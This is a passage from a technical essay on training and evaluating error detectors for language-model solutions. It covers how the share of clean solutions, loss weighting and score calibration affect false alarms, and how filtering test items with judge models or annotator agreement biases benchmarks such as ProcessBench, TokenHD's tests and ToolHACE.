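Most of the text in a faulty answer is correct, so a detector trained only on faulty answers gets many examples of correct text but none of a fully correct answer. It can therefore learn to flag the most suspicious passage in every answer, which works well in training but later produces a false alarm on every correct solution.

It can also find errors by elimination. Suppose that every faulty solution has eight steps, exactly one of them wrong, and that the error is equally likely to be anywhere. A detector reads from left to right, is sure that the first seven steps are sound, and cannot tell whether the eighth is. If every training solution contains an error, the eighth step must be the wrong one. If a share c of the training solutions is clean, the chance that the eighth step is wrong is

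(1 − c) / (1 + 7c).

| Clean share of the training set | Chance that an unclear last step is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 93% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 11% |

Making correct solutions 10% of the training set removes about half of the false certainty, but making them 1% removes very little. The last step usually contains the final answer, so without enough correct solutions, the detector tends to rate final answers it cannot check as likely errors.

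A detector that learns from whole-answer labels needs clean solutions in its training set. One example is LCA, which pools its step scores into one prediction. On a wrong answer, the loss falls as the step scores rise, and only clean solutions push the scores down. If the training set contained only wrong answers, a detector could fit it perfectly by giving every step a score of 1. Jia and colleagues make this requirement explicit in their proof for LCA. For any group of correct beginnings, the probability that one occurs in a wrong solution, divided by the probability that one occurs in a clean solution, must stay below some fixed number M. Without clean solutions, this ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

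The tolerable mix depends on the pooling temperature α. Take two-step solutions that share a sound first step, and a detector that already scores everything correctly. Each wrong solution pushes the first step's score up with strength e^(−1/α), and each clean solution pushes it down with strength 1/2. (This holds the pooling weights fixed during the update, as Jia and colleagues do.) The score of the sound step therefore starts to drift upwards once wrong solutions outnumber clean ones by more than

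½ · e^(1/α) to 1.

At α = 1, that happens when 58% of the solutions are wrong. At α = 0.2, it takes almost 99%.

Jia and colleagues avoided the problem in their comparison of pooling methods by building a balanced set from PRM800K. They labelled each trace by whether people had found any error in it, threw away the step labels, and kept 30,000 traces, half of them with errors. On this set, pooling with α = 0.2 performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the human step labels.

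### Balance between answers and balance within them

A training set can be balanced by answers or by tokens, and it can have too many faulty answers but too few faulty tokens. In this example, every answer has 500 tokens, and every faulty answer has a 20-token mistake. The number of faulty answers, 49,000, is roughly the size of TokenHD's filtered set, but the numbers of clean solutions are invented.

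| Training set | Answers with an error | Tokens inside an error |
|---|---|---|
| 49,000 faulty answers | 100% | 4.0% |
| The same plus 5,000 clean solutions | 91% | 3.6% |
| The same plus 49,000 clean solutions | 50% | 2.0% |

Too many answers in the training set contain errors, but too few of the tokens are wrong. Adding correct solutions improves the balance between answers but makes wrong tokens even rarer. Giving wrong tokens more weight in the loss compensates for their rarity but doesn't add any error-free answers for the detector to learn from, so a builder may well need both methods.

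The imbalance is milder for detectors that score individual steps. If an eight-step solution has one wrong step, 12.5% of its steps are wrong. If the builder trims each solution after its first error, a mistake at step 4 makes up 25% of the remaining steps.

How many clean solutions are enough? If the aim is to learn how faulty answers differ from sound ones, the smaller group limits what the detector can learn. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, groups of n₁ and n₂ are worth as much as

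4n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

samples split evenly. The 49,000 faulty answers with 5,000 clean solutions are worth about 18,000 balanced samples, and with 49,000 clean solutions they are worth the full 98,000. This is only a rule of thumb, and it ignores what the detector learns from correct text inside faulty answers. But clean solutions cost little, since the policy model writes them anyway and the judges have already read them.

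Some work in reinforcement learning uses a similar calculation. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents PROF, a filter that generates more answers than it needs and keeps a subset for training the policy model. It keeps the numbers of right and wrong answers as close to equal as the supply allows, because an even split maximises the variance of the rewards. It also ranks the two groups separately. With a single ranking, a filter meant to improve quality could unintentionally change the mix, and the same could happen with detector data.

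The main detector projects provide no direct evidence on what share of correct solutions is best. Min and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues vary the labels, the loss, the pooling or the amount of data, but none reports training the same detector with different shares of correct solutions. A simple experiment would train the detector on the same faulty solutions plus 0, 5,000 or 49,000 correct ones, then count the errors it finds and the correct solutions it flags.

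### How the mix shifts the scores

A detector's scores carry the mix of its training data into use. Suppose that a detector scores whole answers and that its scores are accurate on its training mix, so that 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are wrong. Let π be the share of wrong answers in training and π′ the share in use. The corrected score s′ follows from the original score s:

s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × π′/(1 − π′) × (1 − π)/π.

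If 90% of the training answers were wrong but only 10% are wrong in use, a score of 0.9 has to be corrected. The score is equivalent to odds of 9 that the answer is wrong. Dividing by the training odds of 9 and multiplying by the odds in use of 1/9 gives 9 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/9, which is a corrected score of 0.1.

| Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 |
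| 0.999 | 0.92 |

A builder who wants to flag only answers that are more likely wrong than right would have to raise the threshold on the original score from 0.5 to about 0.988.

The correction changes every score but preserves their order. The training set therefore doesn't need the same mix of correct and incorrect solutions that the detector will see in use, provided it has enough of both for the detector to tell them apart. The correction doesn't help a detector trained without correct solutions, because π is then 1, the last factor is 0, and the formula sets every score below 1 to zero.

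The formula also assumes that correct solutions look the same in training and in use, and that incorrect ones do too. If the correct training solutions all come from easy problems, the detector may flag a correct solution to a hard problem, and changing the threshold to prevent this would also let real errors through.

Weighting the loss shifts the scores in a similar way. Under TokenHD's weighted loss, with 4% of tokens above the error threshold, the best score for a token that has a 4% chance of being wrong is 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 then flags every token with more than a 4% chance of error, which finds more mistakes but raises more false alarms. The builder could get the same effect by lowering the threshold of an ordinary detector. But the weighting must also have improved the ranking of tokens, because when Min and colleagues compared the two losses at about the same performance on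 clean solutions, the weighted loss was better at finding errors on all four mathematical benchmarks.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Even with the right threshold, how useful a flag is depends on how many answers are wrong. For example, a detector might check 10,000 answers, flagging 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
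|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The detector is the same in every row. Nearly all its alarms are correct when half the answers are wrong, but most are false when only 5% are wrong. For 94% of its alarms to be correct at that lower rate, it would have to flag only about one correct answer in 380 while still catching 80% of the wrong ones.

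A better policy model makes fewer mistakes, so correct solutions matter more in the detector's training and faulty ones are harder to collect.

### TokenHD's results on clean solutions

Min and colleagues add "a small set" of clean solutions but don't give its size. They report how the trained detectors perform on clean test solutions, which have a correct final answer and no error marked by GPT-5 or o3. The score is the percentage of tokens the detector leaves unflagged. The untrained models in this table were prompted to find errors.

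| Model | Math-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 98.94 | 100.0 | 95.84 | 98.37 |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 94.83 | 90.12 | 89.31 | 93.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 99.84 | 100.0 | 99.72 | 99.76 |
| TokenHD-8B | 98.71 | 98.44 | 95.84 | 97.61 |

Training lowered the 0.6B model's score in every column, and did the same for the 1.7B and 4B versions. The drop is less serious than it looks, because a detector that never flags anything scores 100. The untrained 0.6B model came close to that, with a token-level F1 of 9.86 on faulty Math-500 answers, compared with 63.64 after training. However, a detector can find errors without raising many false alarms. The judge o4-mini found more errors on Math-500 than any TokenHD detector and left 99.93% of clean tokens unflagged.

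The AIME columns deserve little weight because their percentages are probably calculated from only a handful of clean solutions. Each year's competition has 30 problems, and Min and colleagues sampled two answers per problem from GPT-4o-mini, which solves few of them.

Token percentages are also a poor measure of how many solutions receive a false alarm. TokenHD-8B flags 1.29% of the tokens in clean Math-500 solutions. If those solutions average 500 tokens, that is an average of about 6.5 flagged tokens per solution, but the flagged tokens could be concentrated in a few solutions or spread across many.

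| Length of a false mark, one per affected solution | Sound solutions with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 65% |
| 25 tokens | 26% |
| 100 tokens | 6% |
| The whole solution | 1.3% |

With 25-token marks and 5% of answers wrong, a detector that caught 80% of the wrong answers would be right in only about 14% of its alarms. A detector can therefore score 98.71 and still be nearly useless for deciding which answers to check. Ignoring very short marks can reduce the problem, and a builder can choose the minimum length by counting alarms on correct solutions.

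Min and colleagues also report AUROC, which measures how well the detector ranks tokens. It ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 for TokenHD-8B across the four benchmarks. They calculated it only on tokens from incorrect answers, so it would be the same even if the detector raised a false alarm on every correct solution.

In their experiments with code, adding code and more mathematics answers to the training set raised F1 on faulty answers in the benchmark LiveCodeBench-Lite from 41.30 to 70.16. It also increased false alarms, as the share of clean tokens left unflagged fell from 98.70% to 93.55%. Both results are for code written by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers mention adding clean solutions only for the mathematical data, so a lack of clean code may partly explain the increase in false alarms.

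Combining separately trained detectors can cause many more false positives. A mathematics detector left 95.92% of tokens unflagged in clean mathematics solutions by Gemini-2.0-Flash, but only 26.88% were unflagged after one method merged its weights with those of a code detector. Builders should therefore test a detector on clean solutions after every change, including changes that involve no new data.

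### What the weighted loss does with a clean solution

TokenHD's weighted loss, as printed, gives clean solutions zero weight because it calculates the weights separately for each answer. In an answer where a share e of the tokens is wrong, each wrong token gets a weight of 1 − e and each correct token a weight of e. With yes-or-no labels, the wrong tokens and the correct tokens then have equal total weight, and the average weight per token is 2e(1 − e), which is zero when no token is wrong.

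| Wrong tokens in the answer | Average weight per token |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.180 |
| 4% | 0.077 |
| 1% | 0.020 |
| None | 0 |

The weighting was meant to compensate for the rarity of wrong tokens, and it does so within a faulty answer. But it also gives less weight to answers with fewer wrong tokens.

If weights were instead calculated over the whole dataset, every correct token would get a weight of 0.036, because 3.6% of all tokens are wrong when 49,000 faulty answers are combined with 5,000 clean solutions. The clean solutions would then supply nearly 10% of the total weight on correct tokens. Calculating weights over each batch would give a similar result on average, but a batch with only clean solutions would still get zero weight.

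The TokenHD-8B model page, from the user mr233, links to the code and training data, so anyone reusing the training method can check how the weights are calculated and count the clean solutions.

How the code calculates weights affects how to read the results above. If it calculates them over a batch or the dataset, the results show what a small clean set can do. If it calculates them per answer, TokenHD unintentionally trained its detectors without clean solutions, and they learned to leave most sound text unflagged entirely from the correct parts of faulty answers. That would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show how much better they might have done if clean solutions had contributed to training.

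A builder can keep per-answer weights by setting a minimum weight for correct tokens, for example 0.02. Clean solutions then contribute to the loss, and the weights don't change for answers in which more than 2% of the tokens are wrong.

### Right answers with flawed steps

A solution's reasoning can be flawed even when its final answer is correct and the judges find no errors. Ye and colleagues give the example of a puzzle with four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit, and the solver must find it in as few weighings as possible. The model's solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. That weighing is invalid because the two sides wouldn't balance even if every coin were genuine. The solution still gives the correct answer, two weighings.

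Such solutions are more common on hard problems, and a small model of Ye and colleagues' helps to explain why. Let v be the share of solutions with valid reasoning, and assume that these always reach the right answer. Let ε be the chance that flawed reasoning reaches it anyway. Then the share of right answers with flawed reasoning is

ε(1 − v) / [v + ε(1 − v)].

If ε, the chance that a flawed solution reaches the right answer, is 10%, then about 1% of solutions with right answers are flawed when 90% of all solutions are valid, but 47% are flawed when only 10% are valid. The share is higher on hard problems because more of the solutions are flawed, even if ε stays the same.

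Zhang and colleagues had people check randomly chosen solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the correct final answer. A substantial share contained a flawed step, and that share rose with benchmark difficulty. In ProcessBench, whose solutions come from a variety of models, people marked an error in more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers. Ye and colleagues had Claude check the solutions with correct final answers among 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it judged 26.28% of those solutions to be flawed.

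Judges will catch some of these flaws, so the clean set contains a smaller share of flawed solutions than the full set of solutions with right answers. The table again assumes that judges wrongly flag 2% of sound solutions.

| Right answers with a flaw | Clean solutions with a flaw, if judges miss 30% of flaws | If judges miss 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 26.28% | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 23% | 5% |

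Each of these solutions harms a detector that locates errors as much as an unflagged wrong answer does. TokenHD removes those wrong answers but may then add right answers with the same kind of false label.

The harm appears in detectors trained on labels that depend on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues picked out the ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer but a flawed step, and measured how often detectors located the flaw. There were 94 such solutions in the MATH part, 161 in OlympiadBench and 259 in Omni-MATH, but only 7 in GSM8K, too few to be useful. The table compares these results with results on all faulty solutions for three detectors, all trained from the same 7B model.

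| Training labels | Faulty solutions | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | All | 18.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| | With a right answer | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Human (PRM800K) | All | 48.0% | 35.7% | 29.8% |
| | With a right answer | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Consensus filtering | All | 68.0% | 55.7% | 55.2% |
| | With a right answer | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% |

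The detectors trained on human labels and on consensus-filtered data did about as well at finding errors in solutions with correct final answers as they did overall, except on OlympiadBench, where they did worse. The detector trained on Monte Carlo labels located these errors at only 30% to 58% of its overall rate. Monte Carlo labelling seldom marks a step as wrong when the final answer is correct, so this detector learned to accept solutions with correct answers. It was weak overall, but the further drop on these solutions suggests that the labels were responsible.

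Zhang and colleagues found that every openly available detector they tested, except the Qwen team's own two, located less than half of these flaws on average. Four of the detectors gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were largely grading the answer.

A modest share of flawed solutions in the clean group may do less harm to a detector like LCA, which learns from one label per solution, than to a token-level detector. The sound solutions in the group still push LCA's scores in the right direction, whereas a token-level detector is given an explicit "correct" label on the flawed text itself. Jia and colleagues name flawed solutions with right answers as a limitation of the method, and they used human labels to keep such solutions out of the clean half of their balanced set. Real flaws are also concentrated on hard problems, so the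 damage is likely to be greatest there.

### Which clean solutions to add

Taking clean solutions only from easy problems would keep most flawed ones out, but the detector could then learn to judge a solution by the difficulty of its problem instead of by its reasoning. Correct solutions tend to come from easier problems even without deliberate selection. Suppose a policy model correctly answers 90% of 1,000 easy problems and 30% of 1,000 hard ones. Then 75% of the right answers come from easy problems, but only 12.5% of the wrong ones do. A detector that accepted every answer to an easy problem and rejected every answer to a hard one would be correct 80% of the time.

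Pairing removes this shortcut. The builder takes one clean and one faulty solution to the same problem, so the detector cannot tell from the problem which one is faulty. If answers are independent, two answers per problem, as in TokenHD, would give the model above such a pair for 18% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones. Eight answers would raise this to 57% and 94%. Problems that the model always or never solves yield no pairs, so a builder may want to include some unpaired clean solutions as well.

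Pairing brings in more clean solutions to hard problems, and these are the most likely to contain a hidden flaw. One way to screen them is PROF, in which Ye and colleagues ranked solutions with right answers by their average step score from a process reward model and discarded the lower half. This removed 65.88% of the flawed solutions, compared with the 50% expected from random removal. By these figures, the flawed share fell from about 26% to 18%, and nearly two thirds of the discarded solutions were sound. That loss is hard to justify if clean solutions to hard problems are scarce, and any flawed solution that the reward model rates highly stays in the data. A stronger judge than the ones that labelled the training set would be a better choice, and the builder needs to run it only on the clean solutions to hard problems.

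## Testing a detector when the test data were filtered too

A test can show how much a training filter harms a detector only if the test includes the kinds of answers that the filter removed. Many tests leave out these answers because their builders apply similar rules to the test data. Such a test contains few of the errors that the detector never learned to find, so the filter appears harmless.

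### What TokenHD's test leaves out

Min and colleagues score detectors only on clean solutions and on answers in which GPT-5 or o3 marked an error, so wrong answers that neither model flagged don't count towards any score. If both models overlooked the error in 40 of 400 wrong answers, for example, the test would cover only the other 360, and a detector could miss all 40 errors without lowering its score. The real number may be small, since both models are strong judges, but they do not report it.

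The test also uses a version of the low-agreement rule. Min and colleagues average the marks of GPT-5 and o3 with equal weight, and a token counts as an error only if the average exceeds 0.5. If each model labels an answer once, a token that only one of them marks scores exactly 0.5 and counts as correct. If the two models mark passages that don't overlap, the answer has no error tokens, and F1 is undefined. Min and colleagues do not say what they do with such answers.

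The two models' own scores suggest how often they differ. Against the combined labels on Math-500, GPT-5 scores 86.68 and o3 scores 82.03. If each model was run once, these scores would mean that o3 also marked roughly 76% of the text that GPT-5 marked, and that GPT-5 also marked about 70% of the text that o3 marked. The text marked by at least one model would then be about 75% longer than the text marked by both.

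Min and colleagues checked whether the threshold matters. Moving it to 0.45 or 0.55 changed TokenHD-8B's score by at most 1.66 points on four benchmarks and by 3.37 points on FinQA, a set of financial questions. This is reassuring. However, the baseline Math-500 score in this check is 60.73, while the main results list 64.55 for the same detector at the same thresholds, an unexplained difference larger than any effect of the threshold.

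### What the human ratings can and cannot establish

To check the test labels, Min and colleagues had people rate a sample of labelled answers from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 4.63 for mathematics and science, and 4.55 for code. In mathematics and science, the labels scored 4.69 for accuracy (whether the marked text really contains an error) and 4.57 for completeness (whether the marks cover the major errors).

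These ratings are good, but they can't be converted into an error rate. An average of 4.57 for completeness could mean that 43% of the ratings were 4 and the rest 5, or that 11% were 1 and the rest 5. Min and colleagues do not say how many people took part or how many answers they rated. The raters saw the marks first, and it is easier to approve a mark than to notice a missing one. They also had help from Gemini-3.1-Pro, which may overlook the same errors as GPT-5 and o3. Their rubric is inconsistent. One rule requires them to mark both an error and a later error that it causes, while another requires them to mark the later one only if it adds an independent mistake. Most importantly, the ratings cover only the labels in the test, not the wrong answers left out of it.

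Min and colleagues used different models to label the training and test data, so that a detector can't score well just by imitating the models that grade it. The separation is incomplete because they used labels from GPT-5 and o3 to set the weights of the training judges.

TRIVIA+ shows how much a test with judge labels can mislead. Chen and colleagues measured the same detectors' F1 scores on human labels, on a judge model's labels, and on human labels with 15% of them flipped at random.

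| Detector | Human labels | Judge labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prompted with a few examples | 69.2 | 92.9 | 61.3 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 67.0 | 91.2 | 60.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with fresh ones | 67.5 | 76.3 | 61.1 |
| Fine-tuned 7B model | 66.3 | 70.8 | 62.0 |

Judge labels made every detector look better, but by very different amounts. The two prompted judges build on the same prompt as the judge that wrote the labels, so they repeat many of its mistakes, and the test counts these as correct. The first appears to be right 93.0% of the time but is actually right 73.8% of the time. Random label flips lowered every score. In TokenHD's test, shared mistakes are most likely to benefit o4-mini, which comes from the same company as both labelling models, and any detector trained mainly on o4-mini's marks.

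### Other ways of choosing test items

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's answer matches the output of a tool it has just used, such as a currency converter. Most of the errors are planted, for instance by a program that changes a value in the tool's output so that a previously correct answer contradicts it. Three judges then read each item with its label and decide whether the label is right. The test includes only the 11,606 items (90.6%) whose labels at least two judges confirmed.

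Because the errors are planted, an item can stay even if no judge would have found the error unaided. The filter therefore removes fewer hard items than a rule that requires judges to find the error themselves. But a judge that sees a label may just agree with it. Two of the three judges, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, come from OpenAI and can keep an item without the third judge's agreement. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compare pairs of answers. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

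The published rejection rates are also inconsistent with the removal of 9.4% of the items. The judges rejected 0.3%, 3.2% and 4% of the items, and removal takes two rejections, so the rule could have removed at most 3.5%. Ivanov and colleagues had ten people check 500 items, and the people agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the type of error. Most of the disagreements were borderline cases.

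*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on the steps of an agent that uses tools. Each item offers two possible next actions, and the detector has to pick the correct one. To filter the items, the researchers had GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku judge whether the action labelled correct really was better. They kept an item if all three models agreed with the label, discarded it if all three disagreed, and sent some of the items with split votes to people. They do not explain what happened to the other split items. People agreed with the result on 96 of 100 randomly chosen items.

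Li and colleagues also score GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku, the two models used for filtering, on the benchmark. The filter should favour them because it removes items whose labels they both reject. Yet GPT-5 picked the correct action on only 44.1% of the items from BFCL, one of the four sources, which is worse than guessing. People may have settled mixed votes on many of these items. If not, GPT-5 must have approved many labels that it would not have chosen itself, which would make a unanimous vote to confirm a label weak evidence that the label is right. The benchmark still seems useful for ranking detectors, because those with higher scores also helped agents more in choosing among eight candidate actions or plans.

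Human-labelled test sets are filtered too. *ProcessBench* (2024), the source of many of the scores used to compare filters, assigned three experts to each solution and added up to two more until three agreed on the first wrong step. If no three agreed, the solution was discarded. About 30% of solutions were removed during annotation. *ProcessBench* also discarded wrong answers in which the experts found no error, the same rule TokenHD applies to judges. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a newer human-labelled test for logic and science, lost about 15% of its items during annotation.

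TRIVIA+ keeps its disputed items and settles them with extra votes. Its Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is 0.46. If 35% of labels are "error", as in the finished dataset, two people who label at random in that proportion agree 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.46 then corresponds to annotators agreeing about 75% of the time, because 0.545 + 0.46 × 0.455 = 0.754. Some of the final labels must therefore be doubtful, but the test still includes the hard items.

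For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues used a different kind of filter. To find more errors, they selected questions on which a model's answer shared few words with the reference answer (an overlap score below 0.1). This could leave out subtle errors in answers that closely resemble the reference. They report that detectors did about equally well on answers with scores below 0.01 and answers with scores between 0.01 and 0.1. Both groups passed the filter, so the comparison cannot show how detectors would do on the answers left out.

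The builder of a test set can also select examples on which detectors disagree. *FaithBench* (2024) consists of article summaries that often drew conflicting verdicts from detectors. The detectors in its first ranking scored between 45% and 58% in balanced accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. A later prompting method reached 71.9% with a 7B model, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), so the items were not impossible to classify. Detectors score lower on a set selected for disagreement than they would on ordinary summaries, and higher on one selected for agreement.

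### The same bias in medical testing

Studies of medical tests face the same problem when a scan is unreadable or a blood test gives a borderline value. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that leaving out patients with such results can limit a study to clear-cut cases. This causes spectrum bias, the distortion that arises when a study's patients don't represent the full range seen in practice. Borderline results are also the least reliable. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* reports higher accuracy for test scores outside the most uncertain range.

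Suppose 80% of answers are clear, and a detector is right on 90% of those and 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, but its accuracy on a test with only the clear answers is 90%. Filtering the test data can also change which detector scores highest.

| Detector | Clear answers (80%) | Disputed answers (20%) | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 84.0% |
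| B | 88% | 75% | 85.4% |

If detector A is trained on consensus-filtered data and detector B on all the data, a test set filtered the same way as A's training data would favour A, and the builder would conclude that the filter helped.

If nobody scores the removed items, the detector's accuracy on the full test set can only be given as a range. The table shows the limits of that range for a detector that is right on 90% of the remaining items. The lower limit assumes that it gets every removed item wrong, and the upper limit assumes that it gets them all right.

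| Test set | Share removed | Possible overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHACE | 9.4% | 81.5% to 90.9% |
| LSR-Ben | about 15% | 76.5% to 91.5% |
| ProcessBench | about 30% | 63% to 93% |

The limits assume that every removed item has a correct label, but an ambiguous item may not have one. Disputed items are also not always harder. *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds tests for models that evaluate agents, had people rate their confidence in 150 comparisons. Its filter judges tended to remove comparisons on which people were split, but not those on which people felt unsure. After filtering, average confidence was still only 1.51 out of 2, so people did not find all the remaining items easy. The sample is small, however, and people's confidence may not predict which items a detector gets wrong.

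Medical researchers recommend keeping unclear cases in the results. When the test being studied gives an unclear result, the strictest method, "intention to diagnose", counts it as a mistake. Chen and colleagues used a milder method for ReDeEP, a detector that ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of TRIVIA+ test answers. They kept those answers in the results and gave them a neutral score of 0.5.

Disagreement among annotators is a different problem because the right answer itself is unclear. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a nine-cell table for this situation, with positive, negative and inconclusive results for both the test and the reference standard. A detector test could use the same layout, with "error", "no error" and "annotators disagree" as the reference categories. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*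 requires authors to state how they handled ambiguous results from either the test or the reference standard, and a similar rule would suit detector benchmarks.

Removing disputed items doesn't ensure that the remaining labels are right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer financial questions in several reworded versions. Keeping only consistent answers retained 89.7% of the items and lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the retained set still contained 60% of all the wrong answers. Zhang et al. recommend checking a small labelled sample and publishing the error rate of the items the filter keeps. If a wrong label remains in a detector's test set, a detector that judges that item correctly is scored as wrong.

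### Planted errors are easier to find

Test builders can avoid uncertain labels by planting the errors themselves, but the test may then be much too easy. Chen and colleagues compared HaluEval, in which a model wrote wrong answers on request, with two datasets of naturally occurring errors. They fine-tuned the same 7B model separately on each dataset.

| Dataset | Errors | F1 of a prompted judge | F1 of the fine-tuned model |
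|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Planted | 82.5 | 99.6 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 61.7 | 67.1 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 69.4 | 66.3 |

The fine-tuned model is almost perfect on planted errors, but neither detector reaches an F1 of 70 on natural ones. Part of the gap comes from the share of answers with errors, which is 50% in HaluEval, 29% in RAGTruth and 35% in TRIVIA+. A detector that flagged every answer would score about 67, 45 and 52 respectively. These different shares can't explain why the fine-tuned model beats the prompted judge by 17 points on HaluEval but loses to it on TRIVIA+. The fine-tuned model probably learned what planted errors look like, which is little help in finding natural ones.

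ToolHACE contained two features that gave away its planted errors before Ivanov and colleagues removed them. In 99% of the items where the answer offered an action that no available tool could perform, the answer ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". Answer length alone was enough to identify two other types of error. Even after the repairs, a 2B model trained on ToolHACE reached an F1 of 95.4 at deciding whether an answer contained an error, while models trained on other datasets reached at most 72.0. Training data that match the test data would help on any test, but the size of the gap suggests that some traces of how the errors were planted remain.

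Judges can easily confirm a planted error, so a test set of planted errors has few disputed items. A filter that removes disputed items would remove little from it, and the test would show little harm from filtering.

### A test that would isolate the effect of a filter

The *Athena* comparison of filtered and random samples comes closest to a proper test, but it did not measure how well detectors located errors. A fuller experiment would train the same detector on three sets. The numbers are examples.

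| Training set | Faulty answers | Clean solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | The 30,000 that pass the filter | 10,000 |
| Random, equal size | 30,000 drawn at random from all 60,000 | The same 10,000 |
| Everything | All 60,000 | 20,000 |

Comparing the filtered set with the random one shows whether the filter chooses better samples than chance. Comparing the random set with the full one shows how much the extra data help. In practice, a builder needs to know whether the filtered set beats the full one. Hossain and colleagues use the same principle to compare ways of filtering judges' votes. Every method keeps the same number of items, so any difference between methods comes from which items they keep.

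Clean solutions make up 25% of each set because changing their share would alter the number of false alarms regardless of the filter. It would also help to add a second random set with the same mix of easy and hard problems as the filtered one. If the filtered set gives better results than the ordinary random set but not the matched one, the benefit came from the choice of problems rather than cleaner labels.

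TokenHD's 0.5 threshold also removes unflagged wrong answers, so an experiment on the threshold should put them back or treat them as a separate condition. It should also use ordinary cross-entropy, because TokenHD's weighted loss may ignore those answers.

The test items should be a random sample of what the policy model wrote, taken before any filtering. People should mark the errors without seeing the judges' marks. If an answer was graded wrong but has no visible error, they should first check the grade. If people still disagree after several votes, the item should stay in the results as "unclear". The judges' marks are useful only afterwards, to sort the items into groups. These invented results show why the groups matter.

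| Wrong answers in the test | Share | Errors located, filtered training | Random, equal size | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges agree on the error | 70% | 70% | 64% | 67% |
| Judges disagree | 20% | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| No judge found the error | 10% | 10% | 18% | 22% |
| All | 100% | 58.0% | 55.4% | 58.7% |

A filtered test set would contain only the examples in the first row, where the detector trained on filtered data scores three points higher than the one trained on all the data. On the full test set, it scores slightly lower and finds less than half as many of the errors that the judges missed.

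The smallest group needs the most care because small samples give imprecise comparisons. If two detectors get different results on 10% of the items, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 items but more than 3 points with 100. A random sample of 1,000 wrong answers would contain only about 100 that no judge had flagged. It would be better to have people check, say, 500 unflagged wrong answers and weight that group by its true share when calculating the overall result.

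The analysis should also treat each problem as one observation, not each token or judge's vote. Tokens from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers using the votes of ten judges, treating every vote as independent produced a significant result in up to 28% of cases where counting by item did not.

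As a first step, without training new detectors, Min and colleagues could have people label the wrong answers that their test left out, then run the existing detectors on them. This would show how many of those errors the detectors miss, but not whether the training filter caused the misses.
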